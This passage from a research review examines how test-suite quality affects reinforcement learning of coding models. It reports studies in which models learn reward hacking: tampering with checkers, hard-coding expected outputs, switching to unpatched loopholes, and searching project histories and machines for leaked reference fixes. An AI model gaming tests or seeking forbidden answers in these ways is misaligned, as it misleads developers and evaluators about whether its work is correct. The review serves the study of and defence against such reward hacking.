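*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same environment but also compares training on the loose reward with training on the exact one, which Khalifa and colleagues did not do. The model trained on the loose reward quickly learned to exploit it. A third approach, which combined the loose reward with a learned reward for resembling demonstrations, nearly matched the accuracy of training on the exact reward. It produced very little cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations cheated. An imperfect checker can therefore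 work if another part of the reward discourages exploiting it, though the paper does not claim that this will always succeed.

How readily a model finds a loophole also depends on what it has been told. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat on them very slowly unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), all four models learned to use three loopholes described in their instructions. Forbidding their use delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. All four also learned to cheat when the instructions did not mention the loopholes but earlier training documents had described them.

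These results fit how GRPO works. It can reinforce an exploit only after the model has tried it, and a model that has seen examples or descriptions of it is more likely to try.

### Penalties that leave some reward

Khalifa and colleagues also tried a compromise between the loose and exact checks, deducting 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 points from the reward of 1 when a detector found tampering with the files. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties did so faster. The model continued to improve at the game. Instructions that forbade tampering suppressed cheating sooner but damaged performance, and under the stricter wording the share of problems solved fell to zero.

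GRPO's scaling can cancel a partial penalty for cheating. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight cheats and the rest fail. With the largest penalty, the cheating rollout gets a reward of 0.25 and the others get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, so the cheating rollout receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as with no penalty. If one of the other rollouts solves the problem, this advantage drops to +0.28, and if two do, it becomes slightly negative. The penalty is therefore weakest on problems the model cannot solve, where the incentive to cheat is strongest. Giving detected exploits zero reward avoids this problem.

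### Removing the reward after cheating has begun

Beigi and colleagues ran the code experiment most similar to Helff and colleagues' comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on contest problems, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The loose checker ran only some of the tests, and the software around those tests had three known weaknesses. The correct reward came from a complete checker.

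Under the loose checker, the model at first got better at programming. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its score on the loose tests rose to 0.86. Cheating became frequent at about step 164 and eventually reached 65% of attempts. At about step 180, when the model was cheating on 40% of attempts, the team copied it and continued training the copies under different checkers. The team changed only the reward and did not tell the model about the switch.

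| Reward after step 180 | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Loose checker, unchanged | rises from 40% towards 65% |
| Two of the three weaknesses repaired | 49% to 61% through the remaining one, after 60 steps |
| Complete checker | 6% after 20 steps, later 3% |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% |
| Complete checker for 80 steps, then loose again | returns to 25% within 22 steps |

Switching to the complete checker nearly eliminated cheating, and the share of honest solutions that passed both checkers recovered to about 49%. Fixing only two of the three weaknesses had almost no effect on the overall cheating rate, which was about 65% with all three open. The remaining weakness accounted for 85% to 91% of cheating in each case, which implies an overall rate between 54% and 72%. If a laboratory fixes only the exploits it has noticed, the model may therefore just switch to another.

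The team also tested whether the model still understood how to cheat. They showed it a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited checker would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the answers. The model explained all three points clearly for about 74% of the programs when the reward changed, and for about 73% after training on the complete checker. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the correct reward suppressed cheating without removing the model's ability to cheat.

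That capability is partly desirable, since a good code reviewer should recognise a program that fools a weak test. The quick return of cheating is stronger evidence that something persisted. Cheating took 164 steps to become frequent the first time the loose checker was used, but only 22 when it was used again after the 80 steps of correct rewards.

Even this result may be due to the cheating that remained. The cheating rate had fallen only to 3%, and at that rate about 22% of groups of eight would still contain at least one cheating attempt. That gives GRPO plenty to reinforce once cheating is rewarded again. A fairer comparison would start from a model that had trained for just as long on the complete checker alone and had never cheated.

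Larger models cheated more. With the same loose checker, the final cheating rate was 8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 48% for a 7-billion-parameter one and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter one. This may help explain why Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating on MBPP, where all three models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

The model's assessment of cheating programs also changed during training. At step 40, its reasoning described 82% of a fixed set of these programs as correct solutions. By step 200, it described only 14% as correct and acknowledged that the output was wrong for 74%. A loose checker can therefore reward an exploit before the model's reasoning identifies it as an exploit.

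### What audits of test suites count

Unlike the researchers in the training experiments, who knew where the loopholes were, Rajan searched for them in test suites that other teams already use for training and evaluation. In the November 2026 version of this audit, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the reported issue. On 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%), at least one such patch passed and behaved differently from the reference fix. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, an average of 57.8%.

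The attacker saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5's average fell to 32.0%. Different behaviour is also not always wrong. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the averages were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and, with part of the fix visible, 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. These figures measure what a determined attacker can get past the tests, and they depend heavily on the attacker.

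Patches from ordinary use are less alarming. The table shows Rajan's counts of accepted patches that language-model reviewers judged to be wrong.

| Source of accepted patches | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, a set of training examples | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym training examples | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces training examples | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |
| Top five models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark | 1,344 | 12 (0.9%) |

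A second reviewing model estimated a higher share for SWE-smith, and no person labelled any of these cases. Most of the errors Rajan describes in Open-SWE-Traces are accidental. Seven of the nine are partial fixes or fixes that break something else, and the other two come from tasks whose tests check only unrelated work. SWE-smith includes some apparent cheating, such as a patch with special handling for the exact case in the test. These percentages include accidental errors, so they are not comparable with the 1.2% of worked answers that set off widespread cheating in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

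Rajan also compared the tasks with 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. Among tasks that humans rated equally difficult, the submissions' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on the others. This comparison does not show that loose tests inflate scores by that amount.

All 28 hackable tasks are among the 32 on which the attacker could pass the tests with any patch, right or wrong. Comparing those 32 with the rest gives a gap of 27.1 points. A task with a small, obvious fix is easier both to solve honestly and to attack, so both groups could have high scores without any cheating. When Rajan compared the 28 with random sets of equally passable tasks, the difference was no longer clear (p = 0.09). A smaller effect remained after pooling three attacker runs (p = 0.014). Of the 134 submissions, 130 showed a positive gap, but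 they all attempted the same 49 tasks, so they are not 134 independent confirmations.

The audit also shows that it is difficult to make tests stricter with a language model. Of 105 generated tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. In one run, a language-model judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan's later work on other data went better. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith, it produced a test that rejects the wrong fix and accepts the reference. Running every new test on both fixes shows whether it catches the wrong one without also rejecting the correct one.

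### Attempts that continue when the answer is gone

An agent can also cheat by finding the reference fix and copying it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models still try this when the fix is unavailable. Gui removed later versions of the code from the project history, blocked the network and made the environment read-only. Nine models then attempted 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM), with three runs per task.

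Claude Opus 4.8 was a baseline. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the other eight models searched for the answer. The searches typically began after an honest attempt stalled, and moved from the project's history to its internal storage and then to the rest of the machine. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere.

The models differed widely. One FFmpeg task involved a build problem, for which Gui considers inspecting installed packages ordinary engineering. On the other nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, two MiniMax models each made an attempt on eight, while Kimi K2.7 made none. Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged behaviour in the whole study was on the build task. A task was counted if an attempt occurred in any of three runs, so these counts are not rates per run. Some flagged actions, such as listing installed libraries, could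 also have been innocent.

Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. This is a conjecture, because Gui did not train any models or compare models with known training histories. It is plausible, since a model in the Arctic-SWE experiments came to check the project's later history in almost every attempt when training left that history available. But models could also have learned to search project histories from ordinary programming data, where such searches are normal.

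Developers could provide better evidence by reporting how behaviour changed after they repaired their training environments. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. The company hypothesises that this was due to updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training. However, biased reasoning differs from cheating on tests, and an updated environment need not have a stricter checker. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. Companies change many parts of training between models, so such a decline cannot be attributed to stricter checks without further evidence.

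### What stricter checking can remove

Stricter tests can keep training from accidentally rewarding programs that miss an edge case, and from rewarding programs that recognise only the visible inputs. The experiment by Helff and colleagues suggests that this works best when the strict check is in place from the start, before a shortcut has become common.

A model that has learned to cheat may keep cheating, and may do so differently on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on Countdown, then gave them HumanEval exercises with a few visible tests. Among programs that passed those tests, the share showing signs of cheating rose from 4% before the Countdown training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Instruct model had learned to disable the check in Countdown, but on HumanEval the models mainly hard-coded the expected answers.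 Training the Instruct model with the largest penalty for tampering reduced its share from 38% to 15%, still well above the original 3%.

Stricter tests don't stop some exploits, such as copying the reference fix or altering the checker. Preventing these requires read-only tests, a sealed project history and restricted network access.

Tests that reject correct solutions might encourage cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, includes problems whose tests reject some solutions that the problem statement allows. o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more often on those problems than on the others. The benchmark evaluates finished models, so it does not show that such tests teach cheating during training. But a model that cannot earn a reward with a correct answer has more to gain from an exploit, and a checker that rejects fewer correct programs would reduce that incentive.

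## Which measure of test quality predicts training benefit

No published study appears to have taken several measures of test quality on the same suites and correlated each with training gains. The best-supported way to choose a suite before training is to estimate each suite's TPR and FPR on the model's own attempts, but the case for this rests mostly on theory and a handful of training runs. The table lists the main candidate measures.

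| Measure | What it captures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | Size of the suite | Nothing |
| Code coverage | Share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run | A monitored run of each program |
| Mutation score | Share of deliberately broken programs that the tests catch | A run of the suite on each broken program |
| TPR and TNR | Correct programs accepted, wrong programs rejected | Programs with trusted verdicts |
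| Youden's J | TPR minus FPR | The same |
| Precision | Share of accepted programs that are correct | The same, in the proportions the model produces |
| Leakiness | Share of accepted base-model samples that a stronger suite rejects | Samples from the model and a stronger suite |
| Base-model pass rate | Share of the model's attempts that the suite accepts | Samples from the model |

### Why more tests stop helping

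The number of tests is a poor guide because extra tests often catch the same mistakes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, studied this on 1,840 contest problems with about 37 wrong submissions each. They treat n overlapping tests as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the tests' detections. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of catching a particular wrong program. Fifty independent tests would catch it 99.5% of the time. If ρ is 0.05, fifty tests are equivalent to only 14.5 independent ones and would catch it 78% of the time. Even an unlimited number would catch it only 88% of the time. On the real problems, the detection rate of randomly generated inputs also levelled off below 100%.

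Ma and colleagues propose two measures of what a suite catches. The detection rate, or TNR, is the average share of wrong submissions that the suite rejects. Verifier accuracy is the share of problems on which the suite rejects every known wrong submission. With 50 tests per problem on 270 recent problems, their best method had a detection rate of 90.6% but a verifier accuracy of 32.6%. Verifier accuracy seems to better reflect the risk from persistent errors, since training can reinforce even one bug that the suite misses. But it falls as researchers collect more wrong submissions, and it counts bugs that the model being trained may never write.

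Ma and colleagues also count distinct error patterns, with two tests counting as one pattern if they catch the same wrong submissions. The diversity ratio is the number of patterns divided by the number of tests. A high ratio does not guarantee a high detection rate. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the tests, the ratio was 96.8%, the highest in the comparison, but the detection rate was 79.8%. Random inputs had a lower ratio, 79.4%, and a slightly higher detection rate, 81.1%. Ma and colleagues expect better suites to improve RLVR, but they do not present this as a training result.

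### Many tests for one behaviour

Tests in repository suites overlap even more visibly. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one demanding test or a hundred trivial ones can cover the same function. In R2E-Gym, 43% of tests belong to groups that use the same test function with different inputs, and a few groups are much larger than the rest. Pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests on most issues, and nearly every sampled patch passes most of the tests.

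When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, it can be higher for the easier of two requested changes. In a suite of 12 tests, for example, eight might check old behaviour that no patch breaks, three might check the easier change on different inputs, and one might check the harder change. A patch that makes only the easier change passes 11 tests and earns 0.92, while a patch that makes only the harder change passes nine and earns 0.75, although each makes one of the two requested changes.

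CodeLift groups tests that reject the same patches, then weights each group by the share of distinct patch behaviours it rejects. The eight tests that every patch passes get no weight. If the model's patches include the two above and one that makes neither change, each of the two remaining groups gets half the weight, and both partial patches score 0.5. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with this reward, and the model reached 38.3% on SWE-bench Verified, against 34.6% with the all-tests-pass reward. Training collapsed early when the reward was the raw fraction of tests passed.

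Not all of that gain comes from the grouping, because CodeLift also rewards good intermediate versions of a patch. The result matters most for laboratories that reward partial success, since under the all-tests-pass rule a duplicate test only adds running time and doesn't change the reward. Under either reward rule, the number of distinct groups describes a suite better than the number of tests, but the number of groups depends on which patches the model writes, so it changes during training.

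### Coverage and planted bugs

Software engineers often judge a suite by code coverage. *TestForge* (2025), a paper on generating tests, calls coverage a weak proxy because a test can run a line without checking whether the result is right.

HardTests (He et al.) argues that coverage is also the wrong goal for reinforcement learning, which needs tests that reward only correct programs. Coverage is measured on one particular program, but training produces hundreds of programs for each problem, some using quite different algorithms. A suite with high coverage can also miss slow programs, such as the algorithm that is slow only on chain-shaped trees.

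To support this, they compared HardTests with SymPrompt, a method that aims for coverage, on 163 programs written by GPT-4o. HardTests had a precision of 95.8% and SymPrompt 62.3%. HardTests also covered more lines of the reference solution, 93% against 82%. The argument is sound, but this comparison does not test it, because ranking the two methods by coverage would have given the same result.

Mutation score is a more demanding measure of a suite. To compute it, software makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and counts how many of the broken versions the tests catch. *TestForge* describes it as more robust than other measures but computationally intensive, since the whole suite must run on every broken version. Scoring the suites for 5,000 problems with 100 broken versions each takes 500,000 suite runs. A full training run involves a comparable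 number, but also has to generate programs with a language model.

Mutation score can be only weakly correlated with coverage. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.11 between mutation score and line coverage, which was close to 100% for most suites. Suites with more test functions tended to catch slightly fewer planted bugs (a correlation of −0.31).

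How well coverage and mutation score predict the detection of real bugs depends on whether the tests were written from correct or buggy code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, some coverage measures and mutation score helped show which model's tests caught more real bugs. When the models saw the buggy code, coverage was no longer reliable, and mutation score did not apply because it requires tests that pass on the code being tested.

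A test writer who has the reference fix is better placed than one who has only the issue and the faulty repository. Even with the fix, planted bugs differ from the mistakes a model makes in training. For example, a small edit rarely turns a fast algorithm into a slow one, yet slow programs are common among models' wrong answers to contest problems. No study discussed here links coverage or mutation score to the result of reinforcement learning.

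### Labels that stricter tests overturn

TPR and TNR measure the reward's errors directly, but they are only as accurate as the verdicts used to calculate them. *CodeHacker* (2026), which generates tests meant to break accepted contest solutions, interprets a TPR well below 100% as a success because it takes the newly rejected programs to contain bugs that the old judge missed. *CodeContests+* interprets the same TPR as a sign of faulty tests. Either interpretation can be right, and the rate alone does not show which one is.

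Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* when they added tests to CodeContests. On one problem, the new tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00% but also rejected a fifth of the solutions labelled correct, apparently with good reason. Someone who trusted the labels would have measured a large drop in TPR and might have discarded the better suite. The paper notes that a new failure can mean an invalid test, a mislabelled solution or an unsuitable problem. Chambon and colleagues kept only tests on which human solutions agreed, and relabelled or removed solutions whose labels the remaining tests contradicted.

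Labels can also be circular. Fu and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes every test in a pool that includes both suites they are comparing. Under that rule, neither suite could reject a correct program, so both TPRs should be 100%, but the paper reports 89.1% and 91.4%. Either the labels came from somewhere else or some verdicts changed between runs. Their training comparison does not link these rates to an outcome, because the rates are for CodeContests and the baseline is labelled TACO. The model trained on their tests solved 59.1% of LiveCodeBench problems, against 57.3% for the baseline.

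### One suite, different precision

Precision is useful because it measures how much of the reward goes to correct programs, but it can vary for the same suite. One example is a suite with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, so J is 0.85. The last column gives the average advantage of correct programs over wrong ones in a large group, as a share of its value under a perfect suite.

| Attempts that are correct | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Precision | Advantage gap |
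|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 0.90 | 85% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 0.51 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 9.9% | 0.09 | 27% |

On tasks where a tenth of attempts are correct, nearly half of the rewards from this suite go to wrong code. Raising precision back to 0.90 on those tasks would require cutting the FPR from 10% to about 1.2%. A suite that looks accurate on a mixed set of submissions can therefore give unreliable rewards on the hardest tasks in a training set.

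The advantage gap shrinks less than precision does, because GRPO also learns from the 90% of wrong attempts that the suite rejects. This helps to explain a conflict in the advice to practitioners. Gupta and Joshi list it among the field's open disagreements: Plesner and colleagues recommend giving priority to precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend J. The two are linked. If c is the share of attempts that are correct and q the share that the suite accepts, Rad and colleagues' expression for the gap, J/σ, can be rewritten as

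advantage gap = (precision − c) ÷ (c × (1 − c)) × √(q ÷ (1 − q))

Precision matters only to the extent that it exceeds c, the precision of a suite that accepts programs at random. The last factor penalises a suite that accepts very little, so a suite with perfect precision that rejects nearly everything still gives a weak signal. J alone does not show how the gap changes as the task gets harder. A laboratory that has both error rates and an estimate of c can calculate the gap instead of choosing between precision and J.

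This calculation still assumes random errors. Egashira and colleagues found that checkers with similar starting values of J led to very different outcomes, because some errors were easier for the model to learn. Measuring the rates for each task on the model's own programs would at least reveal a bug that the model writes often and the suite always accepts.

Leakiness comes close to this. If the stronger suite is right, leakiness is one minus the precision on the base model's samples. It doesn't count correct programs that the weaker suite rejects, and in Zhang's experiment it predicted where the reward would leak but not the damage. It also requires a stronger suite, which the laboratory could often use for training instead. Leakiness is most useful when the stronger suite is too slow to run on every rollout, or for deciding which suites to repair.

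The base-model pass rate needs no labels and no second suite. It predicts how many groups will have mixed rewards: with eight rollouts, about 99% of groups are mixed at a 50% pass rate, but only 34% at 5%. This makes it a sensible filter for difficulty, but it is a weak measure of test quality. A low rate can mean a hard task or an unfair test, and the rate can be moderate even when the tests reject some correct fixes. The pass rate also changes with the suite. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* found that removing the most discriminating tests raised the same model's pass rates on the same problems.

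### Suites ranked before and after training

That paper also comes closest to testing a predictor. Its RobustTests method has a language model write programs that pass some tests but not all, then generates tests to catch them. The paper proposes a measure of variety called test case space polarization (TSP):

TSP = (1 ÷ M) × Σ −(n ÷ N) × log₂(n ÷ N)

N is the number of tests, M is the number of faulty programs, and the sum runs over distinct tests, each occurring n times. Presumably, two tests count as the same if they catch the same faulty programs. The sum is an entropy, which is zero if all the tests are the same. For 40 tests, the entropy is 3.3 if they form ten groups of four identical tests and 5.3 if they all differ.

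The team trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems, using about 40 tests per problem from each source.

| Source of tests | Reward | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests method | All tests pass | 65.3% |
| CodeContests+ | All tests pass | 65.4% |
| Tests written directly by a language model | All tests pass | 65.8% |
| CodeContests-O | All tests pass | 66.2% |
| RobustTests without selection for variety | All tests pass | 66.8% |
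| RobustTests without newly generated tests | All tests pass | 66.9% |
| RobustTests | All tests pass | 67.8% |
| RobustTests | Small partial credit added | 68.4% |

Scores still differed when the number of tests was roughly constant, and the paper reports that they rose with TSP. It therefore recommends TSP as a low-compute proxy for a dataset's value before training. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the paper gives no correlation coefficient or variation between seeds, and models trained on the four existing sources of tests scored within a point of one another. The comparison of methods also uses a partial-credit reward only for RobustTests, although the trend persists among versions trained with the all-tests-pass reward.

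TSP may also favour RobustTests, since it uses the same pool of faulty programs that guided the generation of those tests. It also does not distinguish valid tests from invalid ones, so an invalid test that rejects an unusual set of programs increases the entropy. In a manual check, about 10% of the tests that had passed validation were invalid.

Cai and colleagues also reported error rates for each test suite in their six GRPO runs, so more familiar measures can be compared roughly. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the LiveCodeBench score after training. A value of 1 means the measure puts the suites in the same order as the scores do. Precision is calculated by assuming that a quarter of attempts are correct, which is about the starting model's accuracy on the benchmark.

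| Measure | All six suites | Without HardTests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | Not comparable | 0.10 |
| TPR | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| TNR | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Youden's J | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The number of tests predicts training benefit poorly, as expected. J, precision and TNR all predict it well, but their order changes when HardTests, which uses different problems, is left out. A correlation across six suites has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and a correlation across five has to be perfect. Each score comes from a single run. These figures are a reason to prefer measures of reward accuracy to the number of tests, but they are not enough to determine whether J or precision is the better predictor.

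### Lessons from other kinds of checker

Studies of model-based checkers have tested whether a checker's measured accuracy predicts training benefit, using a design that research on test suites lacks. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checkers of mathematics and engineering answers, trained models on the rewards from each of several checkers. Checker accuracy on the benchmark explained 94% of the variation in final accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model and 92% for a 14-billion-parameter one. With the best checker, the larger model's accuracy rose from 24.8% to 47.1%.

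Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy measured before training can only roughly predict even whether training will help or harm a model. In one study they cite, judges with at most 81% accuracy made a model worse and those with at least 92% improved it. In another, a much more accurate checker added only 0.8 points when used as a reward. *Aletheia* (2026), which studies models that judge code, also warns that accuracy alone is often insufficient, and instead tests whether a judge can rank a whole list of programs correctly.

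*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) compared two reward models that score attempts at repository tasks without running tests. When used to pick the best of 32 attempts, they raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when used as rewards for reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

The two reward models differed by 0.095 in AUC, the probability that a correct attempt scores higher than a wrong one. The better model's scores were also about three times closer to the true chance of success. For a checker that only passes or fails programs, AUC equals (1 + J) ÷ 2 if ties count as half, so the difference corresponds to 0.19 in J. This offers some indirect support for J, but the models also differed in other ways. The comparison does show that being good at picking the best attempt is not enough, because GRPO uses the score of every attempt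 in the group.

### A simulator that predicted training results

Chambon and colleagues did the most to predict results before training, although their main goal was fast code. They first added correctness tests and larger inputs to CodeContests' original tests. With the all-tests-pass reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached 43.5% accuracy with no speed requirement when trained on the original tests and 46.9% when trained on the improved ones. Both runs lasted 10,000 steps, or about 30 passes through roughly 1,000 problems, so persistent errors had far more time to affect training than in most of the other studies. The grading also used the added correctness tests, so the model trained on them may have had a slight advantage.

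They then had to choose among many ways of rewarding speed, and trying each one would take a day or more on at least eight machines. Their offline simulator replaces the model's programs with human solutions whose quality and running times are already known. It calculates the reward each solution would earn and plots it against the solution's quality. A useful reward should rise steadily as the solutions get better.

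They compared these plots with actual training results, measured as the share of attempts that were correct and as fast as the fastest 30% of human solutions. Deviation from a straight diagonal line had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the training result, so rewards that tracked quality more closely produced better models. The correlation was 0.79 for how consistently the reward rose and 0.72 for how steeply it rose. Noise in the curve did not predict the training result. The reported p-values imply about 18 training runs.

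These correlations are for speed rewards, and the team had already used the simulator to discard the least promising options. They may not hold for pass-or-fail suites, whose main faults are wrong verdicts, but the same method could still be used. A simulator would draw groups of eight from a pool of the base model's programs, apply each suite and calculate the advantages. It could then report the gap in advantage between correct and wrong programs, and the share of groups in which every accepted program is wrong. Unlike J, these figures reflect the difficulty of the task, the size of the group and the bugs the model tends to write.

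The programs in the pool would need labels from a source independent of every suite being compared, with people checking disputed cases. The suites should cover the same problems and differ in controlled ways. Starting from one thorough suite, researchers could delete tests to let particular bugs through, add unfair tests to reject correct programs, and duplicate tests to change the number of tests without changing any verdict. Without these controlled differences, the measures would rise and fall together, and a correlation with training benefit could not show which one mattered.

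Such an experiment would also need many runs. Suppose the suites' true effects on accuracy have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and random variation between seeds has a standard deviation of 2 points, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues found on repository tasks. With one run per suite, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured effects. Five runs per suite would raise that to 0.86. About 20 suites, or 100 runs, would then give an 80% chance of detecting a measure with a true correlation of 0.7. That would take a lot of compute for a large model but is realistic for the 1-billion-parameter models and short exercises that Zhang used. Researchers should name the measures in advance and repeat the test on a second model, because the best of eight measures on one set of runs will look more predictive than it is.
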